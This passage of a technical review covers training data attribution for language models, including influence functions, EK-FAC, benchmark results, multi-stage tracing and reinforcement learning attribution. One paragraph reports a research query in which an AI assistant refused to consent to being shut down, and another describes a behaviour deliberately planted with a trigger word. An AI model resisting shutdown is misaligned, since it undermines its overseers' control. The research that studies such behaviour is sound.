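The derivation assumes that training has converged to a unique minimum, that the change in the data is small, and that the weights change in proportion to it. Large networks usually have many equally good settings of their weights, in which case the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the loss can curve downwards in some directions, which makes the formula invalid.

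Researchers get around this with two changes. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which is calculated as if the model's outputs depended linearly on the weights and so never has negative curvature. They also apply damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The score then uses (G + λI)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and can be computed for any network.

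These changes also alter what the score estimates, as Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed with small networks. They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted change in test loss with the results of three procedures. Two of these were real retraining, either from the original starting weights or from the finished model. The third found the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which starts from the finished weights θˢ and minimises

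(average change in the model's predictions on the training data) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The procedure makes the trained model worse on the deleted example while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. The table shows how well the influence estimates correlated with each result on images of handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
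|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation is rough because there were so few deletions, but the last column very clearly differs from the other two. A two-layer language model gave similar results. The largest discrepancy there arose because the model had not finished training, so retraining also trained it for longer, which changed it for reasons unrelated to the deleted example.

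Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), not the effect of training without an example, which is what people usually have in mind. They find the PBRF still useful for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples. The difference matters more for claims about where an output came from. Whether an example caused an output depends on how the model would have turned out without it, whereas the PBRF describes a small edit to a model that has already seen it. An example that helped the model form a new internal mechanism early in training could greatly affect how the model turned out but hardly affect the PBRF.

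Some later work measures accuracy against the PBRF itself. For example, *Groups Don't Move as One*, a 2026 paper on the influence of groups of examples, compares its estimates with the PBRF and not with the reweighted training objective. A method can do well on such a test and still predict the results of retraining badly.

Because the change must be small, we can't find the effect of fine-tuning as a whole by adding up the scores of all the fine-tuning examples. Bae and colleagues found that the error from assuming a proportional response rose sharply as they removed more of the data, and removing an entire stage of training is about as large a change as possible.

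### Making the calculation affordable

The curvature matrix for a model with 4 billion weights would have 16 billion billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion weights by approximating the matrix with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

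EK-FAC ignores any curvature that links one layer to another. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two vectors, the activations entering the layer and the gradient at its output. An older method, K-FAC, assumes these two vary independently, so it can store a small matrix for each instead of one enormous matrix for the layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would need about 280 trillion entries for its full curvature, but the two small matrices have 34 million between them. EK-FAC keeps the directions K-FAC finds and then measures how much the gradients vary along each one.

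The program also saves time by multiplying the query gradient by the inverse curvature only once, then comparing the result with the gradient of each training document. It still has to compute a gradient for every document it searches, so Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pre-training corpus.

One of the researchers' queries was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top-ranked passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but otherwise had little to do with it. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but the researchers computed influence on pre-trained models. The scores therefore estimate which passages would make a pre-trained model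 more likely to produce the same words, and do not establish where the assistant got its reply.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of the same work, a small fraction of the data accounted for most of the influence, but no single passage contributed much. The scores were also oddly sensitive to word order, as a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply.

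*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that better estimates of curvature improve the scores, even though the scores rest on assumptions that are far from reality. It tested this only in small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. Most of the error came from K-FAC's wrong estimates of how strongly the loss curves in each direction, which EK-FAC corrects. On language models, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from that correction and used plain K-FAC. It used compressed gradients, which may explain the difference.

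Other methods make different compromises between cost and accuracy:

| Method | How it scores a training document for a query |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Multiplies the two gradients and ignores curvature |
| EK-FAC | Puts an approximate inverse curvature, layer by layer, between the two gradients |
| TRAK | Compresses each gradient with a random projection, often to a few thousand numbers, and treats the model as linear in them |
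| TrackStar | Compresses gradients layer by layer, rescales them by their usual variation and compares only their directions |
| TracIn | Adds up gradient similarity over checkpoints saved during training, weighted by the learning rate |
| BM25 | Counts the words the two texts share, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for length, without using the model |

TracIn is based on a simpler argument than influence functions. One training step on an example changes the loss on the query by roughly minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two loss gradients, so adding up these changes estimates the example's total contribution. The method does not require the model to have reached a minimum, but it ignores how an early step changes the effect of later ones. SOURCE, which also follows the path of training, adds a correction for curvature.

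### A test with invented facts

Checking these methods requires cases where the right answer is known. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such cases by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on facts they made up. They call the result the Controlled Attribution Benchmark.

In the main task, each fact concerns an imaginary function that returns the same value for every input. The names of the functions and values are tokens that the model had never encountered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote documents about each function in seven styles, such as a tutorial or an annotated test file. The query is a request for the function's output on a new input, worded in a way that no document uses. If a fact has N documents, recall is the share of them that appear among the N highest-ranked documents. With 50 facts, random ranking would give a recall of 0.02.

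| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents plus distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, wider projection | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

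TRAK's drop from 0.88 to 0.07 is partly a result of compression. The standard version reduces 130 million gradient values to 4,000, and recall for facts with 50 documents was much higher when the researchers kept about 127,000. The test also varied repetition along with redundancy, so either could have contributed to the drop. Every model in this part of the test trained for about 1,000 steps, so it read each document 200 times when a fact had one document but only four times when it had 50.

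Redundancy is also a problem in principle. If 50 documents contain the same fact, deleting any one of them should barely change the model's answer, so the true effect of each document is close to zero even though the model learned the fact entirely from those 50.

Distractors are single lines in exactly the format of the query that give the output of a different function, which happens to return the same value. Every method did worse with distractors present, and the versions of TRAK fell to zero. The benchmark counts distractors as irrelevant, but they might have some real influence, because a line in the query's format that ends with the right token could plausibly make that token more likely. Yu and colleagues trained models with and without the distractors, and at 50 documents per fact the average accuracy was 90% with them and 100% without. But that comparison adds all the distractors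 at once, so it does not show how the ones that share a query's answer affect that query.

BM25 succeeds largely because the test gives each function a unique name that appears in both the query and the right documents. In a second task, the model learned rules for sending objects to one of two queues. BM25 again scored 1.00 because the rules and queries shared distinctive words, while no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 also needs far less compute. It ranked 5,000 documents in about six seconds, while a job that computed EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity took 39 hours on one A100 processor.

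The correct tracing is known in this benchmark only because the facts were absent from pre-training. The design therefore excludes cases where a fact appears in both stages, or where fine-tuning brings out something the model had partly learned in pre-training. Pre-training still contributes to every correct answer, but the benchmark ranks only fine-tuning documents, so high recall does not show that a method could divide credit between the two stages.

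### How the evidence gets diluted

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two details of how the methods score a document. The first is the loss. Standard methods use cross-entropy, which for a token with probability p is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Their derivatives with respect to p are

cross-entropy: −1/p

negative log-odds: −1/[p(1 − p)]

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is only 1 − p times as large. Suppose the model has learned a fact so well that it gives the answer token in a training document a probability of 0.99. The derivatives are then about −1.01 and −101, so cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of the most useful token in the document a hundredfold. It only halves the gradient of an uninformative token with a probability of 0.5.

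The small gradient is correct in the sense that training again on a token the model already predicts would change the model very little. But someone asking where the model learned a fact wants to find that token. Using log-odds estimates a different quantity, which seems better suited to tracing past learning. An exact inverse Hessian would undo part of the gradient's shrinkage, because the loss is also flatter around confident predictions. This may be why EK-FAC does better than plain gradient similarity.

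The second detail is how the method averages token scores. Suppose eight tokens in a 240-token document score 1 each and the rest score 0. The document averages 0.03, so it ranks below a 12-token distractor with one such token, which averages 0.08. If the method averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the document gets 0.8 and the distractor 0.1.

Both repairs helped. In one model with 50 documents per fact and distractors, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all the tasks, the combination added from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for gradient similarity.

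The repairs are less effective elsewhere. On the routing rules, EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to only 0.55, and the other gradient methods remained at 0.35 or below. TrackStar's recall was still 0.13 with distractors. The best number of tokens to keep also varied by task, and nobody can tune it on a real corpus where the right documents are unknown.

### Documents that state a fact may not be its cause

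Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact. It can give very different results from removing documents and retraining, which tests whether they affected the model's output. Yu and colleagues compared the two on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts that labels the training examples stating each one. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million weights, on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They then removed the 11,522 examples that each method ranked highest and repeated the fine-tuning, with eight random seeds for most methods.

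| Method used to choose the 11,522 examples | Share of the fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts of the same kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| All examples marked as stating the facts | 100% | 9 | 1 |

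Removing every example marked as stating the facts lowered the score by only 9 points. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered it by up to five times as much, even though most of the fact-stating examples stayed in the data. BM25 found the fact-stating examples far better than any gradient method, but removing the examples it selected had less effect.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the influential examples include ones that teach a pattern of answering, such as how to complete sentences about birthplaces in general. The last column supports this, since removing the influential examples also hurt the model's performance on other facts of the same kinds. Pre-training may also have contributed. Because the facts are real, many of them could have appeared in mT5's pre-training data without the model being able to produce them in the required form. Fine-tuning on other examples of the same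 kind might then have been enough for it to do so. This is a guess, because the experiment did not vary pre-training. Using invented facts rules out this kind of interaction between pre-training and fine-tuning.

Similar evidence comes from pre-training. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a chosen property. The property could be a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, or a point of grammar, such as the choice between "himself" and "herself". They first checked that a model trained without those sentences failed the relevant test items, and then whether influence functions identified the sentences in the model trained with them. The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always have the property. Some of these apparent misses may be real influences. Sindlinger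 and colleagues cite work by Dai and others, in which removing influential sentences that lacked the grammatical feature under study reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

### Different methods give different rankings

If methods based on different assumptions agreed, we could be more confident in all of them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested whether 12 methods agree, using 35 models made by fine-tuning seven base models on each of five tasks. The methods belong to four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal activations, text embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap.

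Researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Averaged over tasks and models, accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings. Correlations between the full rankings were also low, and negligible between gradient and embedding methods.

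Even the 75% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate regression for each query and its weight could be negative. Two methods that ranked documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore count as predicting each other perfectly. This may explain why plain gradient similarity and a curvature-corrected version predicted each other well even though their rankings were almost uncorrelated. On general instruction data, two of the gradient methods reached only 56%.

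Different families of tracing methods seem to detect different kinds of similarity. When Schoenegger and Roth read the closest matches, they found that BM25 often grouped examples that shared a prompt template. Methods based on gradients, activations or embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, which differ in topic but show similar assistant behavior. Either kind of similarity could be useful, but a document that ranks first under one method may rank far lower under another.

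A single ranking of training documents is therefore weak evidence that the top ones caused an output. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, for instance about whose data a model depends on. They did no retraining, so their comparison can't identify the best method. It also did not include EK-FAC, TRAK or TrackStar. A ranking becomes much better evidence if someone removes the top documents, retrains the model, and finds a larger change than after removing the same number of other documents.

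### Near-exact estimates and random seeds

Some recent methods, such as MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), try to estimate the effect of retraining more accurately by differentiating through the steps of the training run, so they don't need to assume that the model has reached a minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues considered MAGIC for their experiments but left it out because such methods are hard to scale to many queries.

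Even a perfect method of this kind would describe only one training run, and the effect of a single document is often much smaller than the chance variation between runs. Mlodozeniec and others, cited by Hong and colleagues, attribute much of the apparent error of influence functions to this variation and propose versions of the method that account for it.

Measuring one document's effect by retraining can take thousands of runs. Suppose that removing a document lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average, while accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. A researcher would need 1,800 runs with the document and 1,800 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to the size of the effect. Removing thousands of documents at once, as Yu and colleagues did, makes the effect large enough to measure with eight seeds, but the result applies to the group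 as a whole, not to any single document in it.

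## Can tracing reach back through fine-tuning to the pre-training data?

The influence functions described so far assume a single training stage that ends at the weights with the lowest average loss on all the data. But an assistant is also fine-tuned, which moves its weights away from the point that pre-training reached, so they may no longer be the best weights for predicting web text. The standard formula also does not account for which data came first. Grosse and colleagues computed their scores on pre-trained models, so their results do not show which training data influenced a fine-tuned assistant's reply. To trace that reply to a web page, researchers have to estimate how a small change in pre-training would have affected the model after fine-tuning.

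### A link between the two stages

In *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020), Chen, Si and colleagues proposed what they believed was the first method for tracing a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pre-training data. The calculation is simplest when the developer freezes the pre-trained layers and trains only new final layers. In that case, changing a pre-training example changes the weights that are later frozen, which affects a prediction both directly and through what the new layers learn. The calculation adds up both effects.

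Developers of language models usually update all the weights, and then a problem of principle arises. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum and training reached it, the model would end up in the same place from any starting point, and pre-training would have no influence at all. Real fine-tuning usually stops near its starting point, so pre-training matters a great deal, but nothing in the fine-tuning loss refers to it. Chen, Si and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, use the same idea for larger models and treat fine-tuning as if it minimised

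L_ft(θ) + (α/2) × ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

L_ft is the average fine-tuning loss, θ_pt stands for the pre-trained weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At the fine-tuned weights θ_ft, the gradient of this expression is zero:

∇L_ft(θ_ft) + α(θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0

Now give a pre-training example z a little extra weight ε. The pre-trained weights move as in the single-stage derivation, by −H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z) per unit of ε, where H_pt is the curvature of the pre-training loss. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition gives the resulting movement of the fine-tuned weights:

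(H_ft + αI) × dθ_ft/dε = α × dθ_pt/dε

The change in the loss on a query q is therefore

dL(q)/dε = −α ∇L(q)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula contains an inverse curvature matrix for each stage. The pre-training matrix, H_pt⁻¹, converts the example's gradient into a change in the pre-trained weights. The fine-tuning matrix, α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹, determines how much of that change remains after fine-tuning.

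### How much survives fine-tuning

A model with one weight makes the second step easier to see. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is (h/2)(θ − m)², where m is the best value for the fine-tuning data and h is the curvature. With the penalty, fine-tuning ends at a weighted average of m and the pre-trained value:

θ_ft = (h × m + α × θ_pt) / (h + α)

If different pre-training data had moved the pre-trained weight by 1, the fine-tuned weight would have moved by α/(h + α), which is the fraction of the pre-training change that survives fine-tuning.

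| Penalty α | Survives when h = 1 | Survives when h = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 9% |

Fine-tuning mostly overwrites what pre-training left where the fine-tuning data exert a strong pull, and leaves it in place where the pull is weak. For example, fine-tuning on polite replies to customers would probably leave most of a model's knowledge of chemistry as it was. A network with billions of weights has a vast number of directions, each with its own curvature and therefore its own surviving fraction, so no single percentage describes how much of its pre-training remains.

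In the table's flatter case, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.0001 cuts the surviving part from 99% to 9%. The developer normally trained without this penalty. A researcher adds it afterwards, so the training run does not determine α.

This dependence on α is a particular problem when comparing the two stages. Under the same assumptions, the influence of a fine-tuning example x is −∇L(q)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ ∇L(x), with no α in front. In the one-weight model, the ratio of a pre-training example's influence to a fine-tuning example's is exactly proportional to α. Making α ten times larger would therefore make pre-training look ten times more important relative to fine-tuning, with the same model and data.

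### Tracing facts in fine-tuned models

Bao and colleagues used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature of both stages, which made the calculation feasible. They left out the α at the front of the formula and treated the α inside it as part of the damping. Omitting the front factor does not change the ranking of pre-training documents, but it means their scores can't be compared with those of fine-tuning examples.

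They first checked whether fine-tuned weights stay close to pre-trained ones. They compared BLOOM-560m with its fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ-560m, and Pythia-2.8b with dolly-v2-3b, which another group made from it by instruction tuning. In both pairs, the distance between the two sets of weights was at most 8% of the size (norm) of the pre-trained weights. With α at 0.0001, the penalty would have added only 0.018 to BLOOMZ's final loss of 1.61. A penalty this weak is therefore compatible with the finished models, but the check can't determine α, because an even weaker penalty would have passed more easily. A small distance in weights also doesn't imply a small change in behaviour.

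In the main test, each method had to rank a collection of factual sentences so that those answering a question such as "Where was X born?" came first. At damping values of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, multi-stage influence did better than single-stage influence, BM25 and the other baselines. At 10⁻⁴, it had little advantage over single-stage influence or plain gradient similarity. A large damping constant outweighs the curvature, so every version of the formula reduces to comparing gradients. Changing the damping also changed the assumed link between the stages, because the damping had absorbed α.

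Bao and colleagues describe even their best result as far from perfect retrieval. The test also differs from tracing an answer to its real source, because the sentences came from a dataset of facts paired with encyclopaedia abstracts, and BLOOM may not have read them. The researchers confirmed that 96.81% of the answers, such as city names, occurred in BLOOM's pre-training data, but the facts themselves may not have. As with the benchmarks for single-stage methods, a sentence that states a fact may not be the text that made the model learn it.

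In a case study, Bao and colleagues asked dolly-v2-3b where fortune cookies originated, and it wrongly answered China. Among the Wikipedia articles in its pre-training data, the one with the highest influence score explains that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made a very similar cookie in the 19th century. The researchers had first narrowed the search to documents close in meaning to the query, so the top result was likely to be relevant whatever the influence scores were. The article contradicts the model's answer but could still have contributed to it, because it also mentions Chinese restaurants. It could equally be a false match. Only retraining the model without the article could distinguish the two, and the researchers did not do that.

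### Following the steps of training

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, replace the invented penalty with quantities that a developer can look up or measure. Their method, SOURCE, starts from the fact that one step of gradient descent turns a small shift δ in the weights into (I − ηH)δ, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature. Multiplying the factors (I − ηH) for every step gives the shift's effect on the finished model. Doing this exactly requires the weights from every step, and the largest exact calculation that Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of was for a model with 300,000 weights.

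SOURCE instead divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. A segment of K steps then multiplies an earlier shift by exp(−ηKH). If pre-training and fine-tuning are the two segments, the part of a pre-training change that survives fine-tuning in a direction with curvature h is

exp(−ηKh)

Suppose fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so that ηK is 10. For h = 0.001, 99% of the change survives under both SOURCE and the penalty formula with α = 0.1. For h = 1, 9% survives under the penalty formula and less than 0.005% under SOURCE, a difference of a factor of about 2,000. The two methods therefore differ mainly where fine-tuning has a strong effect.

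SOURCE is more likely to describe a real training run accurately, because it uses the learning rate and the number of steps, which are recorded. Its formula also implies that stages with few steps and a low learning rate erase little of what came before. Instella-MoE's peak learning rate was 5,000 times lower in preference training than in pre-training, so preference training probably left most earlier effects in place. However, practical optimisers rescale their steps, which complicates the comparison.

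The evidence for SOURCE on models trained in two stages comes from image classifiers. In one test, the researchers trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by four different angles, then continued training on digits at a fifth angle. They retrained it many times with random halves of the first-stage data. SOURCE predicted the resulting changes in the network's outputs on the fifth angle better than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn did, and it did well in a similar test on another image collection. But both stages had the same task and the same kind of objective. The largest model in the study had 120 million weights and was trained in only one stage. When the researchers removed single examples instead of large groups, every method became much less accurate.

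### When the model writes its own training data

The penalty method and SOURCE both assume that the later training data would stay the same if the earlier data changed. That makes sense for supervised fine-tuning, where people choose the examples in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, so a change to pre-training would also change the later training data.

Suppose the model writes answer y with probability p(y), and the answer earns a fixed advantage A(y), which is its score relative to other answers. The average update is the sum over all answers of p(y) A(y) ∇log p(y). Its derivative with respect to the weights is

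sum over y of p(y) A(y) × [∇²log p(y) + ∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ]

The first term in the brackets describes how the update would change if the answers stayed the same. The second term accounts for the different answers a slightly different model would write, and a method that uses only saved answers misses it.

The missing part can be large. When a model writes eight answers per prompt, as in Olmo 3's training, and pre-training leaves a 1% chance of a rewarded behaviour in each answer, about 8% of prompts produce at least one example to reinforce. At a 10% chance, about 57% do. A modest change in pre-training can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning has examples to reinforce, and no fixed list of training examples contains this interaction between the stages.

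Tracing is difficult even within the reinforcement learning stage. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A short supervised warm-up introduced a link between two nonsense words, "frobnitz" and "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a random half of the model's answers could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". Earlier retraining experiments with a very similar set-up had confirmed the cause by showing that removing the rewarded answers lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

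Attribution methods ranked the rewarded answers four to five times better than chance, but mostly by finding the steps at which the model was learning something. A ranking by gradient size alone, which contains no information about the behaviour, also did four to five times better than chance, and it matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. Answers in this kind of training produce a gradient only when the scores within a group differ, and the bonus created such differences.

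When Nautiyal scored answers one by one, the results varied between runs and even between tests of the same saved checkpoint. With one set of freshly generated answers, a method ranked an answer containing the behaviour above one without it 62% of the time, after a correction for how fluent the answers were. With another set, the figure was 53%, which is consistent with guessing. However, the gradient of the trigger word itself pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, so tracing single tokens may work better than tracing whole answers.

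The planted behaviour also came from two stages of training. In one of the retraining runs, the model still produced the nonsense word 65% of the time after Nautiyal removed every rewarded answer, because the warm-up had already established the link. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution more practically, to filter out answers before the model trains on them. Such a filter can improve training without identifying where a behaviour began. Neither study tries to trace a behaviour through reinforcement learning to the pre-training corpus.

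### From a component to the text that shaped it

Influence functions can also trace a part of the model instead of an output. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, apply them to induction heads. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head continues repeated patterns: if the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, it raises the probability of "B". Their formula differs from the standard one in two ways. A measure of how well the head does its job replaces the loss on a query, and the gradients and curvature cover only the head's own weights:

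influence of z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here f is the measure of the head's performance.

They worked with four models of 14 to 160 million weights from Pythia, a family with public training data and checkpoints. For each model, they scored all the text from the period in which induction heads form. They then repeated that part of training and either left out the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, or repeated them. Leaving the samples out delayed the heads or weakened them during this period, and repeating the samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect, which supports the ranking.

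The influential samples were full of repetition. They included XML, LaTeX, code, database records and even meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The researchers had a language model extract the patterns from the top 2,000 samples for the smallest Pythia and write programs that generated similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the heads' scores by 10 to 16% in all four models by the end of the period. Text based on the largest model's own top samples worked less well on that model, raising the scores by less than 3%.

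Yet models trained with and without these samples eventually reached similar scores, and the heads still developed to some extent when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in the period. The repetitive text mainly affected how soon the heads appeared. Someone who compared only the finished models would find almost no difference, although the text had a clear effect during training.

Models with stronger induction heads also made better use of the earlier part of a long text. Chen, Luo and Pan take this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, the ability to learn from material in the prompt. They acknowledge that another factor might be involved. For instance, repetitive text could strengthen the heads and improve in-context learning separately.

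Their method is narrower than its name suggests, because it counts only a sample's direct effect on the chosen head and ignores effects that pass through components earlier in the network. For models of 1 and 7 billion weights, the researchers inspected the top samples but did not retrain the models. All of this work is within pre-training, so tracing an assistant's behaviour this way would also require showing that the component survived fine-tuning and that the behaviour still depends on it.

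### Influence at different points in training

A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training can show effects that are not visible in the final weights. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show this first in a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network learns broad categories before narrow ones. While it is learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" helps it with "sparrow". Later, when learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example makes it worse on "sparrow". The researchers confirmed the pattern by retraining without selected examples. Briefly leaving out an example had the largest effect when its estimated influence was at its peak.

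To measure influence at an unfinished checkpoint, they avoid the inverse curvature matrix. They sample many sets of weights near the checkpoint and see whether the losses on two pieces of text rise and fall together:

influence of z on q = −covariance(loss on z, loss on q)

In Pythia models, the influence of repeated patterns on each other began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. This timing roughly matches earlier findings on when induction heads develop. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training and interfered with each other later, as the model learned to tell them apart.

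Lee and colleagues gave repeated patterns extra weight at different times while training a small language model. Induction heads formed much faster if the extra weight came when they were just starting to develop than if it came earlier. Chen, Luo and Pan found that influential text worked equally well whether they took it from an early or a late part of the corpus, as long as the model was trained on it while the heads were forming. These results suggest that when a model is trained on such text matters more than which samples are used.

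TracIn and SOURCE add up a document's contributions over the whole training run, so contributions of opposite sign cancel. If a document lowers the loss on a query by 3 units early on and raises it by 3 later, its total is zero. That total may correctly describe the document's effect on the finished model, but it does not show that the document contributed to an early stage of learning.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated which kinds of text did most to move the weights towards their final values, using 18 Pythia variants with 154 checkpoints each. Literature had more influence early in training, and scientific and technical text gained influence later. Movement towards the final weights need not improve any particular ability.

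### Searching the whole corpus

Tracing facts to pre-training text is unreliable even for a model without fine-tuning. In the retraining experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the property under study for sentences such as "There are few cars". For facts, the share was at most 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Some of the sentences that mention one part may be real influences, since a model could learn to favour "France" as an answer from the many sentences that mention it alone. Sindlinger and colleagues searched only a sample of about 5 million sentences. They also cite work by Ruis and others on models of 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared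 among the 500 highest-ranked only 30 to 55% of the time.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces responses from the OLMo models by searching their training data for identical text. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so a program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. The system finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training data and keeps those with the rarest combinations of tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by BM25. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from all the training stages. Tracing a response of average length takes about 4.5 seconds.

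Because the system covers every stage of training, it can show where a phrase occurred. In one example, the model solved a math competition problem, and a step of its calculation appeared word for word in the post-training data. But the pre-training corpus has nearly 3,000 times as many tokens as the post-training data, so any common phrase is likely to appear there whether or not that text influenced the output. The model might also have produced the same words without being trained on the matching document. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against interpreting the retrieved documents as having caused the output.

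Exact matching can miss real sources as well. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank a code snippet's true source first after its variables were renamed, because each new name broke up the match. The same would apply to a paraphrased argument. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B, 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the gap. Still, finding where a model's phrases occurred gives little information about why it judged an act wrong.

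### Judging attribution by its use

Attribution scores are hard to verify as a record of how training shaped a model, so one response is to judge them by what developers can do with them. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that attribution should help developers find properties of text that improve a model and turn them into rules for choosing new training data. A ranking of documents applies only to the training run it came from, whereas developers can test a rule on other corpora and models. They propose comparing such rules with selection methods that need less compute, giving each approach the same total compute, including any used for attribution. They accept that their position fails if the rules do not do better on text that was not used to find them.

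Coalson and others tried to trace toxic output in a Pythia model with 160 million weights back to its training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and with odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised only the most influential 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Penalising the same tokens also reduced toxicity in models of up to 1 billion weights. All of these models used the same corpus, so it is unclear whether the finding would help with new text or be worth the resources required.

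Matlin and colleagues also separate five questions that people tend to run together:

| Question | Suitable evidence | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
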